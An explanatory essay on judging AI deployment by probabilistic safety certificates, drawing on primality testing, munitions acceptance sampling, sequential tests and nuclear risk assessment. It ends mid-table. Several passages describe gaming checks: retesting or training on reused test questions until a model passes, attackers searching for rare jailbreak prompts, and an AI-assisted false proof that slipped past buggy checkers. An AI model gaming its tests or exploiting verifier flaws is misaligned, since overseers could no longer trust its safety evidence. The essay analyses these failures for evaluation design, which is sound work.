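# Deciding whether to deploy AI on the strength of probabilistic safety certificates

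## What a probabilistic safety certificate says

A safety certificate is a statement that a system meets a safety requirement. It relies on a verifier, which is any procedure that checks the system and gives a verdict, such as a test, a proof checker or an engineering analysis. A deterministic certificate states that the system meets the requirement in every covered case, given stated assumptions. A probabilistic certificate states that the system fails at no more than some rate, or meets the requirement with some confidence, or both. Regulators have approved ammunition, nuclear reactors and airliners on probabilistic certificates for decades. AI developers often can't offer a stronger guarantee, because it is usually infeasible to prove that a large neural network meets a requirement in every situation it might encounter.

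Even with a probabilistic safety certificate, somebody has to choose an acceptable failure rate and compare the certificate with it. The acceptable failure rate is the highest rate at which they will approve deployment. The comparison is easy to get wrong, mostly because people confuse one probability with another.

### Proofs have conditions too

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) expresses the difference between the two kinds of certificate in symbols. For a scenario x, f(x) = 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not. A deterministic proof shows that f(x) = 0 for every scenario in some set. A probabilistic proof shows that the average of f(x), weighted by how likely each scenario is, stays below a threshold θ. Because f is always 0 or 1, that average is the failure rate.

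He and colleagues write about robots, cars and other machines controlled by AI. They favour the probabilistic route because the number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of variables in the environment, and nobody has yet proved that a driverless car will never crash in real traffic. They also consider a probabilistic proof as reliable as a deterministic one, which seems too generous. Both hold only for a given model of the environment, but the probabilistic proof also depends on the weight given to each scenario. Suppose a fleet of cars moves to a snowier city. If the original set of scenarios included snow, a proof about every scenario in the set still holds, but a bound on the average may not, because scenarios that used to be rare are now common. Engineers call this distribution shift, meaning that people use a system in different conditions from those in which it was tested.

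Deterministic certificates also have weak points, even in computer-checked mathematics, which is about as strict as verification gets. Lean is a language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer checks step by step. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the language, gives a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The misstated theorem compiles, although no proof of it would. The post also reports that OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and that for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

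The checker can also be at fault. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The argument was invalid, but Lean's official checker accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traced the error to a check missing from the program. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues have since added a checker with its own proof of consistency. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) points out that this proof assumes the underlying set theory is consistent, and that the compiler and runtime may still have bugs.

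In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Mathematicians did more than confirm that it compiled before certifying it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists their checks. Experts had vetted the statement, dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that the code proves that exact statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Together, these four checks brought the result as close to certainty as anyone gets.

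### Where the probability comes from

A probability in a safety certificate can come from three places, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

The probability in a safety certificate can come from the verifier's own random choices. The system is fixed, and the verifier draws at random which checks to run on it. If the random numbers really are random, the chance of a wrong verdict follows from mathematics alone. A sceptic can always rerun the procedure with fresh random numbers.

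The probability in a certificate can come from sampling the inputs. A tester draws cases from the operational profile, which lists the possible inputs and the probability of each one occurring in use, and counts how often the system fails. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) define a neural network's error as the sum of the profile's probabilities over all inputs that the network gets wrong. This sum is the probability of failure on a random demand, a measure that the industrial standard IEC 61508 also uses. It describes the system under a particular profile, so it must be recalculated if the profile changes.

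The probability can also come from the analyst's uncertainty about the world. An engineer may be 90% sure that a simulator models wet brakes correctly. The simulator either does or does not, and no coin or sample is involved. In the usual terms, which Bensalem and colleagues use, aleatoric uncertainty is scatter that no amount of training removes, and epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that better knowledge could reduce. The engineer's 90% is epistemic, and repeating an experiment will not show whether it was the right number. Analysts often combine all three sources into one figure, so a reader cannot tell how much of it is arithmetic and how much is opinion.

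The claim "this system fails in at most a fraction p of cases" differs from "this system never fails, with confidence 1 − a". The confidence level is how often a statistical procedure gives a correct bound when repeated. Suppose p and a are both one in a thousand. Under the first certificate, the system can keep failing once in every thousand uses for as long as it runs, and the certificate is still correct. Under the second, the system never fails unless the certificate is wrong, in which case the certificate puts no limit on how often the system could fail.

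For conventional safety-critical software, assessors sometimes argue that a program will never fail because it might contain no faults. Bensalem and colleagues call this notion "possible perfection" and doubt that it carries over to machine learning, where failures are too easy to find. That leaves claims about how often a system fails. He and colleagues give only thresholds of this kind, such as one failure in 10,000 items for a robot that handles objects and one in a billion flight hours for aircraft. These two rates can't be compared without knowing how many items the robot handles in an hour.

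### Testing for primes

The Miller-Rabin test for prime numbers is a clear example of a probabilistic certificate in daily use. Cryptographic software needs large primes to make keys, and *Prime and Prejudice* (Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, 2018) notes that the test is one of the most widely used ways to recognise them. To test an odd number n, the software first writes n − 1 as 2^e × d, where d is odd. In each round, it picks a random number r between 1 and n − 1, called the base, raises r to the power d, and keeps the remainder on division by n. It then squares that remainder up to e − 1 times, again keeping only the remainder each time. The number n passes the round if the first remainder is 1 or if any of the remainders is n − 1.

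A prime passes every round, while a composite number, one with smaller factors, usually fails. For example, 91 is 7 × 13. Here n − 1 = 90 = 2 × 45, so d is 45 and no squaring is necessary. With base 2, 2^45 leaves a remainder of 57 when divided by 91, and the test identifies 91 as composite. With base 10, the remainder is 90, and 91 passes. It passes with 18 of the 90 possible bases.

The test is useful because a theorem guarantees that every composite number passes for at most a quarter of the bases. If the verifier draws a fresh random base for each round, a composite number passes k rounds with probability at most 4^-k. For forty rounds, this bound is 2^-80, a typical target in cryptography.

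In this primality test, all the probability comes from the verifier's own choices. The certificate is of the "never" type. It certifies that the number is prime, with a known limit on how often the procedure passes a composite. Random testing can support this claim only because every composite number fails the test on at least three quarters of the bases. No such theorem exists for an AI system, which may misbehave on one input in a billion, so random tests of an AI system support only a claim about the fraction of inputs on which it misbehaves.

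The test is based on a deterministic one that Gary Miller published in 1976. Miller's version tries every base up to a limit, but its correctness depended on the generalized Riemann hypothesis, then unproved. Lenstra (1979), in *Miller's Primality Test*, simplified it and specified the functions for which the hypothesis had to hold. In 1980, Michael Rabin removed the need for the hypothesis by choosing bases at random, which introduced a small chance of error. Cryptographers adopted Rabin's version, mainly for speed. Alpöge's proof covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which include the functions in Lenstra's theorem. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own machine checks of the proof and found no error. The proof thus removed, in November 2026, the unproved assumption on which Miller's deterministic certificate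 had depended for fifty years.

A procedure that uses random numbers does not necessarily give a probabilistic certificate. The ISO/IEC standard *Information security — Prime number generation* (2020) includes deterministic methods that draw random bits, and explains that "deterministic" means only that the output is correct with probability one. It sets a maximum error probability, such as 2^-100, for the probabilistic methods.

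The figure 4^-k is an upper bound on the probability that a composite number passes k rounds of the test. Users want to know the probability that a number that has passed is composite. Confusing the two is the reversal error, and the difference between them can be large. About 1 in 355 random odd numbers of 1,024 bits is prime, so there are about 354 composites for each prime. Each composite has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing five rounds, so on average up to 354/1,024, or about 0.35, composites pass for each prime that passes. The probability that a number that has passed is composite could therefore be as high as 0.35/1.35, or about 26%. Five more rounds reduce this bound to about 1 in 3,000.

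The true figure is far lower than 26%, because most composites fail on many more than three quarters of the bases. Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance (1993) studied numbers drawn at random in *Average case error estimates for the strong probable prime test*, and the formula that Albrecht and colleagues take from them puts the chance that a survivor is composite below 2^-120 for 1,024 bits and five rounds. A later paper, *Further investigations with the strong probable prime test*, proves that this chance is at most 4^-k for random numbers of any size from two bits up. People who made the reversal error about random numbers therefore had the right answer, but it doesn't follow from the worst-case theorem. Proving it also required information about how common the composites that pass on many bases are.

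Those proofs also assume that nobody chose the number to fool the test. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, set its number of rounds from the average-case results, which call for fewer rounds as numbers get larger. Albrecht and colleagues constructed 2,048-bit composites that OpenSSL's default test declared prime one time in 16, against a documented rate below 2^-80. Other libraries did worse because an attacker could predict the bases. GNU GMP started its random number generator from the same state each time, so the bases depended only on the number under test, and the team built a 1,024-bit composite that always passed GMP's test at up to 15 rounds. Several libraries drew bases from a short fixed list, which allowed composites that passed every time, however many rounds the user asked for. The quarter in the theorem is a quarter of all bases, so an attacker who knows which bases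 are coming can look for a composite for which they all fall in that quarter.

This matters because some software accepts numbers that strangers claim are prime, and a composite disguised as a prime can let an eavesdropper recover the keys. OpenSSL avoided the worst of this because it applies a second condition to such numbers. In *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*, two of the team, Massimo and Paterson, later put part of the blame on documentation that does not clearly state how reliable the tests are.

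### What a run of clean trials supports

Most safety testing has no theorem like the one about composites, and the tester simply runs the system many times. Suppose it fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If that chance is no more than a, then a clean run would have been a surprise for any system with a failure rate of p or worse, and the tester can reject such rates with confidence 1 − a. Solving (1 − p)^n = a for n gives ln(a)/ln(1 − p), and for small p this is very nearly

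n ≈ ln(1/a) / p.

For 95% confidence, ln(1/a) is almost exactly 3, so about 3,000 trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most 0.001 per use. A system used a million times a day could fail 1,000 times a day without contradicting the certificate.

| Confidence | Trials for 1 failure in 1,000 uses | Trials for 1 in 10,000 | Trials for 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3,000 | 30,000 | 3.0 million |
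| 99% | 4,600 | 46,000 | 4.6 million |
| 99.9% | 6,900 | 69,000 | 6.9 million |

Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra trials, because a appears inside a logarithm. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence makes the permitted error fifty times smaller but takes only 2.3 times as many trials. Lowering the failure rate by a factor of ten takes ten times as many. A developer who announces 99.9% confidence has therefore done less testing than people might assume, and it is more useful to ask about the failure rate.

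The reversal error can occur here too. Suppose 100 developers each submit a system. One system never fails, and the other 99 fail slightly more often than once in 1,000 uses. Each faces 3,000 trials. About 5% of the bad systems, say five, pass by luck, and so does the good one. About five of the six systems with a 95% certificate therefore fail more often than the certificate states. The procedure still works as designed, because it passes a bad system no more than one time in 20, but the share of bad systems among those that pass depends on what people submit.

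The formula also assumes that trials resemble real use, that someone notices every failure, and that nobody changes the system afterwards. A simulator can supply millions of trials overnight, but He and colleagues warn that testing in simulation can underestimate the risk, because simulations differ from the real world. The zero-failure formula no longer applies after a single failure, so inspectors who want to tolerate a few failures need a sampling plan, like those armies use for munitions.

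### From a bound to a decision

How low should the failure rate be? Suppose that each use brings a benefit B and each failure does harm H, in the same units. At failure rate p the net value of a use is B − pH. Refusing to deploy has a value as well, because people will go on doing the task in some other way, with benefit B0 and failure rate p0. If a failure does equal harm either way, deployment is the better choice when B − pH > B0 − p0H, or

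p < p0 + (B − B0)/H.

The right-hand side is the acceptable failure rate. Suppose clerks make a serious mistake in one case out of 500, a mistake costs $10,000, and an automated system saves $2 per case. The acceptable rate is then 0.002 + 2/10,000 = 0.0022 per case, slightly higher than the clerks' own rate. If the work would otherwise go undone, with no benefit and no risk, and each case is worth $5, the acceptable rate is only 5/10,000 = 0.0005, so the same system can be worth deploying in place of the clerks but not here.

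The p in this rule is an expected failure rate, the average of all the rates the system might have, weighted by how plausible each one is. The 0.001 from 3,000 clean trials is an upper bound, not an expected rate. Using 0.001 as p in the second example gives an expected harm of $10 per case against a benefit of $5, so the answer is no. But an analyst who began by treating every failure rate as equally plausible would, after 3,000 clean trials, arrive at an expected rate of 1/3,002, about a third of the bound. The expected harm is then $3.33 and the answer is yes. A different starting opinion would give a different expected rate.

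Even the upper bound on the failure rate can be too optimistic an estimate of the risk. Suppose an analyst is 96% sure that the trials resembled real use, in which case failures are negligible, and thinks there is a 4% chance that they did not, in which case the system fails one time in ten. She can truthfully say that she is more than 95% sure the failure rate is below 0.001. Yet her expected failure rate is 0.004, four times that bound, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the trials did not resemble real use. When the possible harms are very large, most of the expected harm usually comes from the chance that the failure rate is above the bound.

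Decision-makers can also test a system further before deploying it, or deploy it in a way they can reverse. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a system is good and will bring a gain of 10, and a 10% chance that it is bad and will cause a loss of 50. Deploying at once is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average. With a perfect test beforehand, the operator would deploy only a good system, which is worth 9 on average, so the test is worth running if the testing and the delay together lose less than 5. Now suppose the operator can reverse deployment, and would notice a bad system and withdraw it after a tenth of the loss. Deploying at once is then worth 9 − 0.5 = 8.5, and the perfect test adds only 0.5. In this example, the same evidence makes the test worth ten times as much when deployment is irreversible. The reversible case assumes that the operator would notice a bad system in time and would in fact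 withdraw it.

### Adding and multiplying

Real systems come with many certificates, and the safe way to combine them is to add their failure probabilities. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, however they depend on one another, because any overlap only makes the sum too large. Mathematicians call this the union bound. If a machine has 20 parts and each fails at most once in 100,000 uses, then some part fails in at most 20 of 100,000 uses. A designer can also start with an acceptable failure rate for the whole machine, called a risk budget, and divide it among the parts.

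The chances of error also add up across bounds. With ten bounds at 95% confidence each, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 50%. Raising each bound to 99.5% confidence gives at least 95% confidence in all ten together, and by the zero-failure formula this takes only about 77% more trials.

Multiplying failure probabilities gives much lower estimates of risk but needs much more justification. If two safeguards each miss one dangerous event in 100 and fail independently, the chance that both miss is one in 10,000. Without independence, we can conclude only that both miss at most one event in 100, which is no better than one safeguard alone. Multiplication is valid in the Miller-Rabin test because the verifier draws a new random base for every round, which makes the rounds independent. Nothing similar guarantees that engineered safeguards fail independently, and they often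 share parts and design ideas.

The false Collatz proof shows how this can go wrong even when people are careful. Lean users can run a proof through nanoda, a second checker written by another programmer in another language. Kumar's proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, through a bug unrelated to the one in Lean. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its author had ported that part of the code. De Moura concludes that checking with an independent program still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs and the nanoda developers had already fixed theirs. That is reasonable advice to users, but it doesn't justify multiplying two small probabilities, because the proof was not a random draw. The expression that Lean never inspected was exactly where old nanoda would accept it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out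 that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Any person or machine searching for an input that passes every check is looking for cases where the checks' failures are not independent. In physical systems, common-cause failures can happen without any search, as when one flood disables two pumps.

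## Accepting or rejecting munitions from a sample

An inspector can find out for certain whether a shell works only by firing it, which uses it up. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* points out that testing every bullet would leave none to ship, but that without any testing, soldiers could discover the duds in battle. Inspectors therefore fire some rounds from each lot, a batch made under much the same conditions, and accept or reject the rest based on the results.

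The method came from Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, where Harold Dodge and Harry Romig worked. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) described how to limit the defective material that reaches a buyer while inspecting as little as possible. According to the textbook chapter *Introduction Historical Background*, L. E. Simon was directing sampling at the Army's Picatinny Arsenal by 1934, Bell Laboratories began helping the Army Ordnance Department with war standards in 1936, and Dodge and Romig completed a set of ordnance tables in 1942. *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982), a Bell Laboratories article, traces the military's later standard, MIL-STD-105, back to these wartime plans.

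### Sampling plans and their two errors

A sampling plan consists of a sample size n and an acceptance number c. The inspector draws n items at random and accepts the lot if no more than c of them are defective. Take n = 50 and c = 1. If a fraction p of a large lot is defective, the chance of acceptance is

(1 − p)^50 + 50p(1 − p)^49,

where the first term is the chance of no duds and the second is the chance of exactly one.

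| Defective share of the lot | Chance that the inspector accepts it |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 2% | 74% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 10% | 3.4% |

A graph of these chances is called the plan's operating characteristic curve. An ideal curve would drop from 100% to zero at a single defect rate, but that requires testing the whole lot. With any smaller sample the curve slopes, so the inspector will sometimes reject a good lot (false rejection, or producer's risk) and sometimes accept a bad one (false acceptance, or consumer's risk).

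The buyer and seller agree on these two risks before testing. As *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* explains, they choose an acceptable defect rate, a rejectable one, and a risk for each, and these four numbers determine the curve. Suppose they agree that a 1% defective lot should fail at most 5% of the time and a 5% defective lot should pass at most 10% of the time. The smallest plan that satisfies both is n = 132 and c = 3. If they waited until after the test to choose c, a seller whose sample contained four duds would have an incentive to argue for c = 4.

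How strict a sampling plan is depends on the sample size as well as the number of defects allowed. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) compares plans for lots of 1,000 pieces that all give a 3% defective lot a 10% chance of passing. If a factory's output is only 0.45% defective, a plan that tests 75 pieces and allows no defects rejects 29% of its lots. A plan that tests 170 pieces and allows two defects rejects 4% of them. Both plans protect the buyer equally against a 3% defective lot, so the larger sample mostly benefits the seller, who has fewer good lots rejected.

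MIL-STD-105 arranges its plans by acceptable quality limit (AQL), which it calls the acceptable quality level. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) defines it as the limit of a satisfactory average over a continuing series of lots. Inspectors will accept most lots at the AQL, but they will also accept many that are worse. The plan with n = 50 and c = 1 would suit an AQL of 1%, yet it passes more than a quarter of lots that are 5% defective. A buyer who wants to know how bad a lot can be and still pass needs the "limiting quality", which is the defect rate at which a lot has only a small chance of passing. If that chance is set at 10%, the limiting quality for this plan is about 7.6%. A decision-maker who treated the AQL as the acceptable failure rate would be getting much weaker protection than they thought.

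### Testing again until the lot passes

A lot that is 10% defective has a 3.4% chance of passing. If the buyer allows the seller to resubmit the lot, and the inspector draws a fresh sample each time, the chance that it passes at least once in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10, or about 29%. The chance rises even though the inspector makes no mistakes and the shells do not improve.

The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963) allows a seller to resubmit a failed lot only after re-examining every unit and removing or correcting the defective ones. Dodge and Romig had designed their tables for tests that leave the product intact, so an inspector could check every piece in a failed lot. A seller of shells can do so only if a nondestructive check, such as measuring a part, reveals the same defect as firing. A military specification for semiconductors,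 *MIL-PRF-19500P*, is stricter and allows only one resubmission, after the seller has traced the failures to a defect that screening can remove and screened the entire lot for it. The second sample is twice as large and must contain no failures. If a seller skipped the screening and resubmitted the 10% defective lot, a sample of 100 with no duds allowed would pass it about one time in 38,000.

The other defence is to adjust inspection to the seller's record. Under the 1989 rules, inspectors switch from normal to tightened inspection as soon as they have rejected two lots within five consecutive ones. Resubmitted lots don't count, so a seller can't improve its record by trying again. Inspectors return to normal inspection after accepting five lots in a row. If they reject a total of five lots under tightened inspection, they stop inspecting until the seller has corrected the cause.

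These rules can be effective even when each sample is small. Suppose a factory's lots are all 5% defective. Normal inspection with n = 50 and c = 1 has a 28% chance of accepting such a lot, and tightened inspection with n = 80 and the same c has a 9% chance. The factory would soon be on tightened inspection, and five more rejections would follow within about five or six lots. On average, the buyer would accept little more than one bad lot before inspection stopped. The rules also give factories an incentive to make good lots, because ten acceptances in a row can qualify a factory for reduced inspection, which uses smaller samples.

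An AI developer who tests a model, retrains it after a failure and tests it again is in a similar position to the seller. Retraining may have fixed the problem, in which case the model deserves to pass, but if it left the failure rate unchanged, the odds of an eventual pass rise with each attempt, as they do for shells. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 uses and the developer needs 3,000 clean trials in a row, which by the zero-failure formula supports a claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A developer who restarts the count after each failure will eventually succeed, after about 19,000 trials on average. Reusing the same test questions is worse, because the developer can train the model to pass them without making it safer on any others.

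One remedy is to make each successive attempt harder to pass. To keep the total chance of false acceptance below 5% however many attempts there are, the developer can allow 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous allowance for each one after that. For a failure rate of one in 1,000, the first attempt then takes about 3,700 trials without a failure and the tenth about 9,900, which is practical if each trial costs little. Counting the attempts is the harder part, because a developer who tests in-house can choose to report only the last one, whereas a munitions inspector knows about every lot that a seller submits. To enforce such a rule, a regulator would have to require developers to register tests before running them.

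### Wald's sequential test

Wartime inspectors were also tempted to stop tests early. *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* gives an example in which inspectors fire 1,000 shells and reject the lot if five fail. They can safely stop at the fifth failure, because more firing can't change the decision. But inspectors felt entitled to stop whenever a lot looked very good or very bad, and the Navy asked the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University whether they were right.

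An inspector using an ordinary fixed-size test cannot accept a lot early without changing the test's error rate. Suppose the inspector plans to fire 50 rounds and accept the lot if at most one is a dud (n = 50, c = 1), but accepts it at once if the first ten all fire. A 10% defective lot has a 35% chance of getting through ten rounds without a dud, so its overall chance of acceptance rises from 3.4% to 35%, even though the inspector still fires all 50 rounds whenever the first ten include a dud. The 3.4% figure is correct only if the inspector would have fired all 50 rounds however the first ten went.

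Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians Survivorship Bias and Sequential Analysis* (2020) quotes the recollections of Allen Wallis, who directed the group. Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman suspected that a test designed for early stopping could outperform one with a fixed sample size, but they doubted that they could work out the mathematics. They took the idea to their colleague Abraham Wald, who at first guessed that such tests might exist but would be less powerful than the usual ones. A day later he telephoned to say that they were more powerful and that he knew how to construct them. Wald published the theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), after the war in Europe had ended.

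An inspector can use Wald's sequential probability ratio test to meet the same requirements as before: at most a 5% chance of rejecting a lot that is 1% defective, and at most a 10% chance of accepting one that is 5% defective. After each shot, the inspector calculates how many times more probable the results so far would be if the lot were 5% defective than if it were 1% defective. This likelihood ratio starts at 1. A dud multiplies it by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and a sound shell multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The inspector rejects the lot if the ratio reaches an upper boundary, accepts it if the ratio falls to a lower one, and otherwise fires another shell.

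Wald put the boundaries at (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α), where α is the chance of false rejection and β is the chance of false acceptance. Here they are 18 and 0.105. Every sequence of shots that ends in rejection is at least 18 times as probable with the bad lot as with the good one. Inspectors can't reject more than 100% of bad lots, so they can't reject more than 1/18 of good ones, or 5.6%. By the same reasoning, they accept at most 10.5% of bad lots. These limits are slightly above the 5% and 10% that the parties asked for, but the true rate of false rejection is only about 3%, because a dud usually pushes the ratio well past 18.

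The inspector accepts the lot if the first 55 shells are all sound. A dud adds about 39 to the number of sound shells required. The inspector rejects the lot if two of the first nine shells are duds, or three of the first 49. On average the test uses about 85 shells if the lot is 1% defective and about 70 if it is 5% defective, compared with 132 for the fixed plan.

The sequential test saves shells on lots whose quality shows early. A fixed plan needs a sample large enough for the doubtful lots, and the inspector has to test that many shells from every lot. The sequential test occasionally takes more than 132 shells, most often when the true defect rate lies between the two that the parties chose. But Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average at either of the two chosen defect rates. Casselman writes in *The Legend of Abraham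 Wald* that thousands of wartime production facilities used the technique.

### Tests that allow stopping at any time

Statisticians have since developed tests that remain correct no matter when the tester stops. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) calls a test "anytime valid" if its chance of rejecting a true hypothesis stays below the agreed limit at any stopping time. In acceptance testing, the hypothesis is that the system is too dangerous, so rejecting it wrongly means accepting a system that should have been refused.

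Such a test can be described as a series of bets. An inspector starts with $1 and bets against the claim that at least 5% of a lot is defective. She multiplies her money by 0.99/0.95 (about 1.042) for each sound shell and by 0.2 for each dud. If exactly 5% of shells are duds, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, so the game is fair. If more are duds, she loses money on average. In either case, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20. She can therefore check her winnings after every shot and accept the lot as soon as she has $20, and she will wrongly accept at most 5% of lots that are at least 5% defective. If she finds no duds, she accepts after 73 shells. A fixed test with the same protection needs only 59, but she would have to set that number in advance instead of being free to stop at any time.

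*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to decide when a developer has tested an AI agent enough. Its method bounds the probability that the next session will reveal a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. In experiments with about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions, in which 538 kinds of failure were distinguished, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to bring this bound below 10%. It gave tighter bounds than a standard method that is valid only at one fixed time, so allowing testers to stop early need not loosen the bound. Still, a 10% chance of a new kind of failure in each session is high, and the bound does not account for how serious that failure would be.

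Some stopping rules for AI tests lack this protection. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) suggests repeating each prompt until the estimated failure rate stabilizes, which it found usually happens within 20 to 50 samples. That saves money, but a stable estimate can be wrong. If a model fails on a prompt once in 1,000 tries, there is a 95% chance that 50 samples will show no failures and the estimate will stay at zero. For models that are still learning, *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) warns that running a sequential test on their outputs afterwards is invalid, and it builds the test into the training loop instead.

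### Why an AI model is not a lot of shells

Inspectors can trust a sample of shells because the whole lot already exists and they choose at random which ones to fire. Every copy of an AI model has the same flaws, so testers have to sample inputs instead, and most of the inputs that matter don't exist yet. Li and colleagues assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as real use, or differ from it in a known way. Unmeasured distribution shift would violate that assumption.

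Hostile users are a bigger problem. The enemy can't choose which shells a gunner loads, so a lot with one dud in a million is excellent ammunition. But if one prompt in a million makes a model give dangerous help, an attacker can search for that prompt, use it every time and share it with others. The failure rate for that attacker may be close to 100%, whatever the average over ordinary users. Sampling more ordinary use at random doesn't solve this, just as primality tests designed for random numbers failed to catch disguised composites.

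A prompt isn't equivalent to a single shell, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that many prompts produced no failures in up to three tries, but that measured failure rates rose with more repetitions. Models with similar benchmark scores differed substantially under repeated testing, and some failures persisted even at the setting meant to remove randomness. A test that runs each prompt once therefore samples both the prompts and the model's possible answers, and can easily miss a rare answer to a common prompt.

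The standards also depend on having many lots. A developer releases only a few major models a year, and each may differ greatly from the last, so a regulator could wait years to see five rejections. For isolated lots, the Department of Defense's 1989 edition recommends choosing a plan by its limiting quality and consumer's risk, and a regulator judging a single model should do the same. The edition's plans go no lower than an AQL of 0.01%, or one defect per 10,000 items. That rate may be acceptable for clerical errors, but it would be far too high for serious harm from a model with millions of users.

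Acceptance sampling works much better for output that an AI system has already produced. The standard lists "data or records" among the items inspectors can sample, and a week's worth of insurance decisions drafted by a model qualifies as a lot. The decisions are finished, a supervisor can draw them at random, and an attacker can't add new ones after the check. Checking a decision doesn't destroy it, so the supervisor can use Dodge and Romig's original procedure. With 1,000 decisions, she checks 170, releases the batch if no more than two are wrong, and otherwise checks all 1,000. If the model gets 0.45% of decisions wrong, she will check about 205 per batch on average. A batch with 3% wrong has a 10% chance of being released without a full check.

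## Licensing nuclear reactors from estimated accident probabilities

Engineers cannot test a sample of reactors to failure to measure how often they melt down. By 1975, ordinary water-cooled power reactors in the United States had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is a reactor-year), and none had melted its fuel. By the zero-failure formula, that record supports 95% confidence that fuel melts less than once in 67 reactor-years. To support a rate below one in 20,000 reactor-years with the same confidence, a hundred reactors would have to run for 600 years without melting. Pumps, valves and operators fail much more often, so engineers can count those failures and use them to calculate how often a core would melt. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment, traces the chains of events that lead to an accident and estimates how often each chain happens and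 how bad the accident would be.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) was the first to apply the full method to nuclear plants. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed about 60 people on the study, which took three years and cost about $4 million. They examined two plants in detail, one of each common American type, and extended the results to the 100 plants they expected to be running by about 1980. An official study in 1957 had estimated how bad an accident could be, but engineers then had no good way to estimate how likely one was.

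### Event trees and fault trees

A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, because radioactive fragments in the fuel keep producing heat. If the cooling fails for long enough, the water boils away and the core melts. An event tree begins with an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence. Its frequency is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of each later branch on the path, given the events before it.

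One of Rasmussen's sequences begins when a plant loses grid power, which happened about once every five years. The outage disables the plant's normal means of removing heat, so a backup system has to pump feedwater. The backup fails about 1.5 times in 10,000 when the grid is down. Operators can still save the core if grid power returns within about an hour, but one time in five it does not.

| After the plant loses grid power | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year | Core |
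|---|---|---|---|
| Backup feedwater works | 0.2 × 0.99985 | 0.19997 | Intact |
| Backup fails, grid power returns within an hour | 0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.8 | 0.000024 | Intact |
| Backup fails, grid power stays off | 0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 | 0.000006 | Melts |

This sequence therefore melts the core about once in 170,000 reactor-years. The middle probability in the calculation, that the backup system fails, depends on the earlier events in the sequence. With grid power available, the backup system fails only 0.4 times in 10,000. Without grid power, the electric pumps rely on diesel generators, and this plant shared one of its generators with a neighbouring reactor that would need it at the same time.

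The analysts had no record of whole backup systems failing, so they used a fault tree to calculate the probability of such a failure. A fault tree starts with the failure of a system and works backwards to its causes. Suppose a system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and both draw water through one valve. The system fails if the valve sticks or if both pumps fail. If the valve sticks once in 100,000 demands and each pump fails independently once in 1,000, the system fails in about 1/100,000 + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) of demands, or 11 in a million. The calculation multiplies the probabilities of independent failures that must happen together, then adds the probabilities of the alternative causes, as in the union bound.

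Analysts add up the frequencies of all the accident sequences that end in a melted core to get what regulators now call the core damage frequency. For the pressurised-water reactor, the more common of the two American types, leaks of different sizes contributed as follows.

| Width of the break | Breaks per million reactor-years | Melted cores per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Over 6 inches | 100 | 3 |
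| 2 to 6 inches | 300 | 6 |
| ½ to 2 inches | 1,000 | 20 |

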